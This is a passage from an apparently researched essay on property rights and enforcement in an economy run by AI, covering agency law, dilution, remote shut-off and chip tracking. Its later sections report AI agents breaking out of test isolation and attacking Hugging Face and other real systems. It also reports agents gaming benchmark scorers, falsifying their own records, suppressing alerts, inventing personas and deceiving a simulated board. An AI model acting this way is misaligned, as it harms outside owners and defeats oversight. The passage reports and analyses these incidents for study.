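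Most chief executives would find it hard to get an AI system that obeyed them over their own board, because they would rent it from a developer that also serves their rivals. The head of an AI developer is in a stronger position, but he would still need the staff who train the system to go along with a plot that might take months, without any of them resigning or telling the government. Sceptics of this safeguard reply that he chooses the staff and might get their agreement one small, plausible step at a time.

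An AI system could also be loyal to a company's management without anyone plotting to make it so. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that AI agents covered up fraud and violent crime in tests where a company's interests conflicted with the law. It attributes this to a gap in alignment training, the part of training meant to make a system behave as people intend. Most earlier tests measured whether an agent would turn against the company, but shareholders also need to know whether it would help managers deceive them.

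### Lawful deals at the owner's expense

Managers can do a lot of damage without disobeying anyone. Suppose a company is worth £1 million and has 1,000 shares. One investor owns 100 of them, a 10% stake worth £100,000. The company then issues another 1,000 shares to a friendly buyer at £100 each, a tenth of their value. The company is now worth £1.1 million but has 2,000 shares, so the investor's stake falls to 5% and is worth £55,000. The share register is still accurate and still lists her 100 shares.

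English law gives existing shareholders first refusal on new shares that a company sells for cash, but holders of 75% of the votes cast can waive this right. Directors must use their power to issue shares for a proper purpose, so a shareholder might persuade a court to undo a sale of new shares if she can show that the directors' purpose was improper.

Overpaying a supplier is harder to prove. Suppose a company makes a profit of £50 million a year and spends £800 million a year on supplies from a business in which its managers have an interest. If it pays 2% too much, it loses £16 million, almost a third of its profit. Spread over millions of invoices, a 2% difference looks like ordinary variation in price. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess business decisions that directors made honestly, since otherwise any failed venture could end in court.

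AI systems that issue and pay the invoices could make such a scheme faster and more complicated. An AI auditor could also make it easier to detect, by comparing each price with thousands of similar sales. Which effect is larger depends mostly on who can see the data. Managers always can, but a small shareholder usually sees only a few pages of annual accounts.

### Owners who sign their property away

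A sufficiently persuasive AI system might not need to hide anything from the owner. It could talk her into selling her shares for very little or accepting an agreement she doesn't understand. If she signs, the registrar changes the entry, the bank makes the transfer and a court will enforce the agreement.

English courts can already set aside a contract that somebody obtained by fraud or undue influence. If a person entrusts her affairs to someone and then makes a deal with him that ordinary motives don't explain, he has to show that she decided freely. A court could treat the developer of a trusted AI adviser similarly. But these rules were made to deal with people such as greedy relatives and dishonest carers. They work when a judge can see that the deal was strange, and a very capable persuader could arrange a series of deals that look reasonable.

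An owner could also have her own AI adviser. Catalini and colleagues expect persuasion to matter much less once software agents do the buying, because the agents would choose based on data. But anyone who wants her shares will then try to influence the adviser instead, or to own the firm that supplies it. Kolt notes that for-profit companies develop the most advanced agents, that agents can deceive and manipulate their users, and that they do not by default show the single-minded loyalty the law expects of a human agent.

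Two advisers from competing developers would be safer than one, because each could gain from exposing the other's bad advice. But courts treat independent advice as evidence that a person decided freely, so if both advisers are wrong, the owner will find it harder to undo the sale than if she had asked nobody. A simpler precaution is to put the property in a trust whose trustees must all agree to a sale. She can then no longer sell quickly, but nobody can take everything by persuading her alone.

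### How far agency law helps

Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the Restatement of Agency, an American summary of the common-law rules for people who act on behalf of others. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, and under her control. The agent must stay within his authority, take reasonable care, keep the principal informed, keep her property separate from his own and put her interests first. Lawyers call the last of these the duty of loyalty, which is one of an agent's fiduciary duties.

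An agent's authority is rarely defined precisely. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when another would have charged $100. Desai and Riedl think he probably acted within his authority, since the job was urgent and he could reasonably believe she would agree. An AI agent must make similar judgments many times a day, for example when its owner tells it to cut costs and doesn't mention safety.

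Software can't agree to serve anyone, and it can't owe a duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the law must move the duty to somebody else, such as the company that deploys the agent. This restores the penalty in the diversion condition, because a director who let an AI system empty the company can lose his house and reputation, even if the system can't. He will want insurance, and the insurer will want to know how he supervises the system. Catalini and colleagues expect AI suppliers to compete by promising to pay when their agents fail. Insurance can compensate an owner for her loss without giving her any more control. It is also least reliable when one widely used model fails in thousands of companies at once and they all claim together.

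Agency law also protects the people who deal with an agent, sometimes at the owner's expense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the doctrine of ostensible authority, under which a principal may have to honour a deal she never authorised if her words or conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent could make it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger. That rule is good for passengers, but it makes the owners of an AI-run company pay for what its agents promise.

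Desai and Riedl think software limits can bind an AI agent more tightly than the law binds a person. A human agent can ignore a spending limit and face the consequences later, but an AI agent has to send a purchase request to the seller's system and the bank's, and either can refuse it. They think developers should also train agents to follow fiduciary duties.

Tests of AI agents in simulated financial jobs suggest that limits on an agent should be enforced from outside it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) gives results for eight models in a role with a cap on how much of an investment the agent may hold. In one setting, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the cap in 2% of the cases in which they acted, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 92% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. In another setting, none of the eight broke it. If a bank rejected oversized orders itself, the cap would hold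 whichever model was used.

This protection depends on the bank being a separate institution that follows the owner's instructions and not the agent's. If AI systems also run the banks, the owner has to ask the same questions about the bank's system that she asked about her manager's. Agents can also hire other agents. The common law lets a human agent appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if the principal appears to consent, and Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report to the owner or only to the AI system that appointed it. In the second case, the owner knows less with each added layer of agents.

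### Keeping the asset and losing its importance

Owners can receive the value of an asset without controlling it. Someone who owns an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of companies, controls none of them but receives her part of their profits. If AI managers pay her honestly for decades, she loses nothing, because she never had control. Owners can also keep control of an asset but lose value, as the landowners of the industrial revolution did.

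Landlords of that time knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly all he produced beyond his own needs. They didn't know what a factory on the same land would earn, so they charged its owner a market rent, and he kept the rest and built more factories. Owners of today's capital could similarly fail to capture the gains from businesses they don't understand. Buying a little of everything is only a partial defence, because the fastest growth often happens in new firms that no index includes, and some of those firms fund their growth from profits without selling shares.

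Small losses of this kind compound. If existing owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, they have lost half of it within seven. The argument depends heavily on how much owners lose in each round and how long a round lasts, and nobody knows either figure for an AI-run economy. If AI systems can't own property, the gains would go to other people, namely the founders and backers of the new firms.

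To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose a family owns 1% of all wealth. Every enforcer honours its title, but its holding grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 30%.

| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The family's holding | £1 million | £1.63 million |
| All wealth | £100 million | £1,379 million |
| The family's share | 1% | 0.12% |

The family is 63% richer and has lost about seven-eighths of its share.

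A gap of 25 percentage points for ten years is a strong assumption. An economy growing that fast would be short of capital and would pay well for it, so owners of assets returning 5% would sell them and buy into the new firms if they could. L Rudolf L's frozen ranking depends on owners being able to do this. Dilution mainly threatens people whose wealth is tied up in old assets, such as farmland on a long lease, and people whom the new firms have no reason to accept as investors.

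The effect on the family depends on what it wants to buy. If AI systems make food, medicine and machines very cheap, £1.63 million could pay for a better life than anybody has today. But some things, such as land in a particular city, stay scarce however fast the economy grows. If the price of that land rises as fast as total wealth, the family can afford about an eighth as much of it as before.

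## Keeping others out: fences, locks and remote shut-off

Owners also have to deal with trespassers and thieves, who have no claim on their property. Courts and police can remove them, but usually only after they have done damage. Most owners therefore rely first on fences, locks and guards, and increasingly on devices that switch a machine off remotely.

### When keeping people out is worth the cost

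The exclusion cost of an asset is what its owner has to spend to keep others away from it. Spending the money makes sense only if it saves her more than it costs:

V × (a − b) > C

where V is what the asset yields in a year, a is the share she would lose to others without protection, b is the share she would still lose with it, and C is the yearly exclusion cost. Suppose passers-by take 30% of an orchard's apples, and a fence would cut that to 5%. If the crop is worth £10,000, the fence saves £2,500 a year, so it is a good buy at £1,000 a year. If the crop is worth £2,000, the same fence saves only £500, and the owner does better to put up with the theft. She has legal title to every apple either way.

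Nobody gains by protecting an asset that yields less than the protection costs. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that people establish property rights when the gains from doing so come to exceed the costs. A new technology can therefore make a right worth enforcing, or no longer worth enforcing, without any change in the law. In an AI-run economy, cheap cameras and guard robots would lower the cost of keeping others out, but cheap robots would also help burglars.

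### Barbed wire on the American Plains

*Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck 2010) studies what happened when the cost of keeping others out fell steeply on a frontier where the law was hard to enforce. English common law made the owner of a cow pay for the crops it trampled. The American colonies, and later the new states, instead required farmers to fence cattle out. A farmer without a "lawful fence" had no formal right to compensation, even if he had good title to his land.

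In 1872 the fences of the United States were worth about as much as all its livestock, and repairing them each year cost more than all levels of government collected in taxes. The Plains had little wood for fences. In 1874 Joseph Glidden, an Illinois farmer, patented the first practical barbed wire. A hundred pounds of it cost $20 that year and $1.80 in 1897. A square homestead of the standard 160 acres needed two miles of fence. At the Iowa prices Hornbeck quotes, a wooden fence of that length cost between $582 and $838 in 1871, while a barbed-wire one cost less than $192 by 1885.

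Barbed wire made the most difference where wood for fences was scarcest, and Hornbeck used this to separate its effect from other changes on the Plains. Using census data from 1870 to 1920 for counties in six states, he estimated how counties with no woodland changed relative to counties with 6% woodland, where many farmers could cut their own rails. He also compared counties with 6% and 12% woodland, where the effect of wire should have differed much less.

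Between 1880 and 1900, the share of farmland that farmers had improved, for example by ploughing, rose 19 percentage points more in counties with no woodland than in counties with 6% woodland. Hornbeck found no substantial difference before 1880, when wire was still rare, or after 1900, when all new fences were barbed wire. He also found no substantial difference between counties with 6% and 12% woodland. During the 1880s, crop productivity rose 23% more in the counties with the least woodland, and the whole gain came from crops that roaming cattle could ruin, not from hay. Land values rose by an amount equal to roughly 0.9% of national GDP.

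Hornbeck's model of a farm explains why a fence can have such large effects. A farmer's profit is

(1 − t) × F − cost of investment − cost of protection

where F is his output and t is the share of it he loses to other people's animals. More fencing lowers t, so he keeps more of whatever he grows, and it becomes worth his while to plough more land. The bigger harvest in turn justifies more fencing.

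Changing the law seems to have done much less. In 1872 Kansas allowed its counties to make livestock owners liable for damage to unfenced crops, and other states tried similar reforms, but someone still had to prove whose cattle had done the damage and make the owner pay. Hornbeck finds little evidence that some of these reforms had any effect.

Part of the benefit of wire may have come from helping farmers manage their own cattle rather than keeping out their neighbours'. If that were the main effect, more counties should have combined crops with cattle. Instead, the counties that wire affected most specialised in one or the other, and cattle production hardly rose. Hornbeck concludes that protection from other people's herds explains part of the growth, but doesn't say how much.

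The study is much weaker evidence about whether fences stop determined people, because the fences it examined had to stop cattle. Ranchers and farmers cut the wire, and they fought "fence-cutting wars" that lasted until the late 1880s. Texas made fence-cutting a felony in 1884. The wire also worked just as well for ranchers who fenced land that wasn't theirs.

### A lock on a solar panel

Unlike a fence, a remote shut-off leaves the asset in someone's hands but makes it useless to him, which can be much cheaper than sending a bailiff to repossess it. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, tested remote shut-off in Uganda with Fenix International, a company that sold small solar power systems on instalments. Fenix could disable a customer's system if payments stopped and turn it back on when they resumed. It also lent existing customers money for school fees, with the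 solar system as security. The project took place in 2019 and 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of School Fee Loans on Educational Outcomes in Uganda*.

The researchers assigned customers at random to four groups. Fenix offered one group a loan secured by the lock and another the same loan without it. A third group was offered the secured loan, but those who accepted then learned that Fenix would not use the lock. The fourth group received no offer. A lock may put off people who don't expect to repay, and it may make those who do borrow try harder to repay. The third group helps separate these effects because its borrowers had been willing to risk the lock but no longer faced it. If they repaid less than borrowers in the first group, the threat itself must have mattered.

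Of the customers offered a secured loan, 44% took it, compared with 51% of those offered an unsecured one. Secured borrowers repaid an average of 73% of what they owed, compared with 62% for unsecured borrowers, and the share who repaid in full was 19 percentage points higher among secured borrowers. About two-thirds of the improvement in repayment came from the threat of being locked out, and one-third from differences in who chose to borrow. Securing the loans raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points, according to the published version of the study (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024). The lender still lost money on the worst third of its secured borrowers, though it had relaxed its usual lending standards for the experiment.

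By locking a borrower's solar panel from afar, a lender can enforce a debt in a remote village without a court or a police officer. But the lender doesn't get the panel back, and its electricity is wasted while it is locked. The median household with a secured loan spent 50 of the first 200 days locked out. The researchers' model implies that, because of this waste, a fairly lenient lock can leave people better off than a strict one.

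The experiment measured how much people would pay to avoid the lock, not how hard the lock is to break. These borrowers were existing customers who wanted their lights on, and the system produced too little electricity to justify hiring an engineer to bypass the lock. A lock gives no leverage over someone who can bypass it or only wants the parts.

### Cars and stolen harvesters

American lenders use the same method on cars, installing a starter-interrupt device that keeps the engine from starting when the lender sends a signal. Gertler and colleagues cite a 2014 press report that more than two million vehicles had such devices, used to secure loans to people with poor credit records. They also cite a Ford patent application for a milder version, which would disable features such as the air conditioning or the stereo.

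The driver usually owns the car, subject to the lender's claim, but the lender controls the shut-off switch and can use it without first persuading a judge that she is behind on her payments. If the lender's records are wrong, she has to dispute them while she can't start the car. Remote shut-off can therefore weaken a legal owner's control as easily as it can strengthen it.

In 2022 a similar lock worked partly in the owner's favour. CNN reported in May that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where no police force could have reached it. A local businessman said the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. But he also said they seemed to have found people to work on a bypass, and could still sell the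 machines for parts.

The dealer still owned this stock, so the remote shut-off protected the owner. After a farmer buys a connected harvester, though, the manufacturer may keep the ability to shut it down. A government could then order the manufacturer to shut down the harvester, or a hacker could steal the access needed to do so.

Whether thieves will bother to break a lock depends on how many machines share it. They profit if

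N × V > D + N × d

where N is the number of machines they can get hold of, V is what each is worth to them in working order, D is the one-off cost of finding a bypass, and d is the cost of applying it to each machine. Suppose a harvester is worth £200,000 to a thief, a bypass costs £2 million to develop, and using it costs £5,000 a time. The thieves break even at 11 machines. The same sums would protect a solar panel worth £200 forever. AI agents could lower D sharply if they become as good at finding flaws in locks as they already are at finding them in smart contracts.

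### AI chips that report their location

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. She interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team had assessed ways to locate exported chips.

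The team thinks only two methods are currently good enough: sending inspectors, and timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. A message can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within four milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but he can make it seem closer only by copying the secret key the chip uses to identify itself and answering from another device.

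Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says preventing it completely would be impossible.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use checks like these, though the bill has since been scaled back. An early draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), also called for a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objected that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. Because they sell the same chips in the United States, an attacker who gained access to the switch might disable American government, military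 and infrastructure systems.

A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The June version (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) covers only chips that leave the country. It allows audits and inventories as well as electronic checks, and may require companies to report attempts at tampering. It states that nothing in it directs officials to require a kill switch or a geofence that would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, but it does not forbid them to require either.

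By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The American government and Nvidia have already begun tracking AI chips. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that rent out AI chips, to install its tracking software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs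 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who refuse. In both cases the customer owns the chips, but someone else decides who can know their location.

Some researchers have proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid code from the manufacturer or a regulator. Such a licence to run would give outsiders far more power than an ordinary remote shut-off, which a thief can often defeat by keeping the machine offline so that the stop signal never arrives. A chip that needs a new code every month would stop if the thief kept it offline. But the chips of honest owners would stop too if the office that issues the codes broke down or fell under the control of a hostile government. In an AI-run economy, that office could have more control over production in practice than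 all the shareholders together.

### Kill switches for citizens

Almost all these switches belong to a lender, a manufacturer or a state. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, considers giving them to ordinary people instead. The essay ranks schemes for sharing wealth by how much control over capital each gives to individuals, and this one gives the most. Every citizen would own some valuable machines or buildings, each fitted with a device that lets her "quickly direct it, shut it down, or even destroy it". Trammell and Ho use the scheme to illustrate direct control over capital at its most extreme. They concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be immensely risky.

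The idea responds to a worry about states that support their citizens with cash. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because industry needed literate urban workers, who found it easier to organise. They could strike if governments or employers ignored them. Once robots do all the work, a strike would stop nothing, but people with kill switches could withdraw their capital as strikers withdraw their labour.

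Trammell and Ho are not certain anyone needs such a weapon. Rich countries have long made large payments to old and disabled people whose labour earns little. But many voters in those countries work or expect to be old one day, so it is hard to know how far the precedent applies to an economy run mainly by AI systems.

Suppose a company runs a machine that belongs to a citizen, who can shut it down remotely. The machine earns £100,000 a year after costs, of which the company owes her £20,000. If the company pays her, it keeps £80,000. If it doesn't, it keeps £100,000 as long as she leaves the machine on, and nothing if she shuts it down for the year. The company therefore expects to gain by withholding the money only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that she will shut the machine down.

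The threat is easy to believe when the company pays her nothing, because she has no income from the machine left to lose. It is harder to believe when the company pays her £18,000 and keeps the other £2,000, because shutting the machine down for a year would cost her £18,000 and destroying it would cost her much more. A ten-day shutdown makes more sense. It would cost her about £490 and the company about £2,250, which is more than the company gained by underpaying her. A switch that she can turn back on therefore gives her a better threat than one that destroys the machine.

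Acting alone, though, she would barely affect a large company, because it could move the work to another machine. Like strikers, owners would need to act together, and each would be tempted to let the others bear the cost. The company could also build new machines without switches. If every machine had a switch at the start but no new machine did, and the number of machines grew by 30% a year, only about 7% would have switches after ten years. Requiring companies to fit a switch to every new machine would itself take enforcement.

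Accidental shut-offs would be frequent in a large country. With 50 million switches, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going off by mistake on a given day, about 50 machines would stop every day. Most companies could cope if the machines were lathes or delivery vans, but shutting off a power station would be more serious, as would a faulty software update that triggered every switch at once. Some owners would also do damage on purpose. If one in 100,000 of the 50 million owners wanted to, that would be 500 people. Requiring several owners to agree before a machine stops would prevent most of this, but then a company would only have to bribe or deceive a few of them to keep the machine running.

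Thieves would have good reason to steal the switches, because someone with enough of them could hold an industry to ransom. Trammell and Ho's device can also direct a machine, so a thief might take over the machines themselves. The malware and cloned voices that can deceive a shareholder about her dividend could also be used to trick her into pressing the button or handing over the key. A poor owner might sell it. A central office could replace lost keys and cancel stolen ones, but it could then cancel everyone's, which would give the state the power that the scheme was supposed to spread.

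The hardest problem to solve is probably that operators could remove the kill switch. They maintain the machine that contains it, so they can study it for years, and in an AI-run economy they would have AI engineers to help. A bypass that works on one machine may work on millions, so it would be worth developing even at a very high cost. The switch would be harder to remove if it were built into the processor, or if the machine stopped unless its owner regularly renewed permission.

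The owner would also need to know that her switch still worked. She could test it by shutting the machine down without warning for an hour a year, which would reduce its annual output by about 0.01%. As long as the operator couldn't tell a test from a real shutdown, it would have to obey both. But the operator could still disconnect the switch after a successful test. The owner would then need a court to order it reconnected and an enforcer, perhaps itself an AI system, willing to go in and make sure that happened.

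## How AI agents treat other people's property now

In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into computers belonging to organisations outside the tests. They were trying to complete a task, and those computers seemed to hold something useful. There is no sign that the agents were seeking money or anything else to keep.

Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, and it concerns computers and data, not houses or bank balances. But an agent that could use someone else's server faces much the same choice as one that could use someone else's warehouse.

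### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had a task they could complete only by cheating.

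*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

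According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and altered another, though the change never reached live software. They stored some of what they took in an account belonging to a user of a different company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that appeared connected with the tests.

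Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for benchmark data and solutions. Wijk and his co-authors, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Unlike burglars, who have a reason to rob almost anyone with valuables, these agents attacked Hugging Face because of a particular, badly designed task, so it is hard to predict whose property agents will find useful in the next such task.

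Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

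OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. In May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and OpenAI found they had taken control of it. The company closed the holes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. After the attack it ended the ExploitGym tests, rebuilt the systems the agents had entered and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model.

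### Other trespasses

Anthropic began reviewing its own records within days of the Hugging Face case, perhaps in response to it. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a version of its model Claude had reached the open internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but most of those runs presumably gave the agent no way to reach a real target, so the rate is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it can reach one.

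Claude had some excuse. Its instructions included a statement that it had no internet access, which was false because Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had misconfigured it. An agent that found a vulnerable system could reasonably assume that the system was part of the exercise. The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that it wasn't:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking.
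- Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, then talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation.
- An internal research prototype, the newest, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Mythos 5's behaviour is the most worrying for owners. Like most people who take what isn't theirs, the agent came up with a reason why it didn't count, even though it had first reached the correct conclusion. OpenAI's models also got onto the public internet during tests at Irregular, which has since told OpenAI that it has dealt with the problem.

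California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its complaint describes further cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the claim that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, says that one site OpenAI's agents targeted held health information. It also describes a May attack on RubyGems, a public software library, that involved hundreds of packages and forced the site to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating.

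According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made 27 incidents public. Those were not 80 successful break-ins, and no court has tested the allegations. Detecting an escape protects property owners only if it leads to a response. On 20 September, OpenAI allegedly detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

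Alarms may also become less reliable. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint cites two of OpenAI's own reports from that autumn. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

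### How often it happens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced some of the few measured rates of unsanctioned action by AI agents. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran one cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 runs, or 8%, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took none.

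In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly pointed this out, it edited its earlier messages. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

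The agents had access to the live internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It also hadn't explicitly told them what they must not do online, as Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes, citing AISI's technical report. The missing instruction is a weak excuse, since few employers have to tell a contractor not to use false identities to deceive strangers. But a clear prohibition might well have lowered the rate, and AISI's test can't show by how much.

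The 8% figure is also less reliable than a sample of 122 suggests, because the runs affected one another. One agent made account details and an offer of collaboration public, and later agents found and used the accounts. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

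AISI later used a full simulation to test an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, again without cybersecurity filters. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures count only completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to try.

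Astra's result suggests that newer models are more dangerous to other people's property, but Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three Anthropic models tested that stopped. These comparisons show that respect for boundaries doesn't automatically increase with capability. They involve different developers and tests, so they don't establish a trend in either direction.

### The check that nobody ran

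ExploitGym also accidentally tested deterrence. Within hours, the agents on the message board had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any of their tasks without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it for a perfect score. They held back because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a scorer would see from their records how they had got the flag and disqualify them, although OpenAI ran no such check.

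So expecting a penalty stopped the agents from taking the easiest dishonest route, even though nobody would have enforced the penalty. But they spent the next few days looking for ways to defeat the scorer instead of going back to honest work, which was impossible for many of them anyway. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data were interested in tampering with their own records. About 7% managed to falsify some entries, though only in small tests.

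Much the same thing happened with the AI managers that gave a simulated board false figures when it threatened to dismiss them. Both cases suggest that threatening an AI agent can make it hide a violation instead of avoiding one. OpenAI's agents knew that the record they could edit was probably not the one that counted, and some edited it anyway in case it helped.

### Ownership among the agents

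While ignoring Hugging Face's rights, the agents developed something like property among themselves. An agent that looked after a shared file was its "owner". Others could post "HOLD" to ask everyone to leave something alone, or "VETO" to block a plan.

In one case, a team had prepared a file that only one agent, B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. A second agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it without permission. It looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would keep watch without changing anything itself.

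Other agents were less considerate. One announced a risky plan and gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto it. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys so that nobody else could issue orders in their name, but at least one then trusted a signature without checking it.

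Within five days the agents had something like a register, with claims, a way to object and a rudimentary means of proving who had said what. This system applied only to members of the group. It is a precedent, though a weak one, for Zvi Mowshowitz's worry that AI systems might take human wealth while respecting one another's property. Nearly all these agents were copies of the same model with the same immediate goal. They also needed each other's help, and had no such reason to stay on good terms with Hugging Face. Agents that work for rival owners might have as little regard for each other as these had for outsiders.

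In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai and colleagues gave a small society of language-model agents limited food and land and let them farm, trade or rob each other. Robbery was common at first. Agents that kept losing submitted to stronger ones in return for protection, until one agent ruled the rest, and farming and trade largely replaced robbery. The result closely follows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's account of how states arise, which was surely in the model's training data. The researchers had also written traits such as aggressiveness and covetousness into the agents' prompts, so the early robberies are unsurprising.

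Piatti and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested whether AI agents restrain themselves when they share a resource nobody owns. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, 25 tonnes remain, the stock recovers to 50, and a second month of the same fishing empties the lake. Across this and two similar settings, the best model prevented collapse in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

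Results with newer models are mixed. In a 2025 study by Masumori and Ikegami, agents on a grid needed energy to survive and could gather it, share it or kill another agent for it. When energy was plentiful, they often shared. Under extreme scarcity, attack rates in the strongest models exceeded 80%. Another 2025 study, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents join a group whose members could pay to punish those who contributed too little. Some ordinary models came to cooperate almost fully, but models trained to reason at length before answering often kept free-riding. Both kinds of model had the option to punish, but it only helped when agents used it and responded to it.

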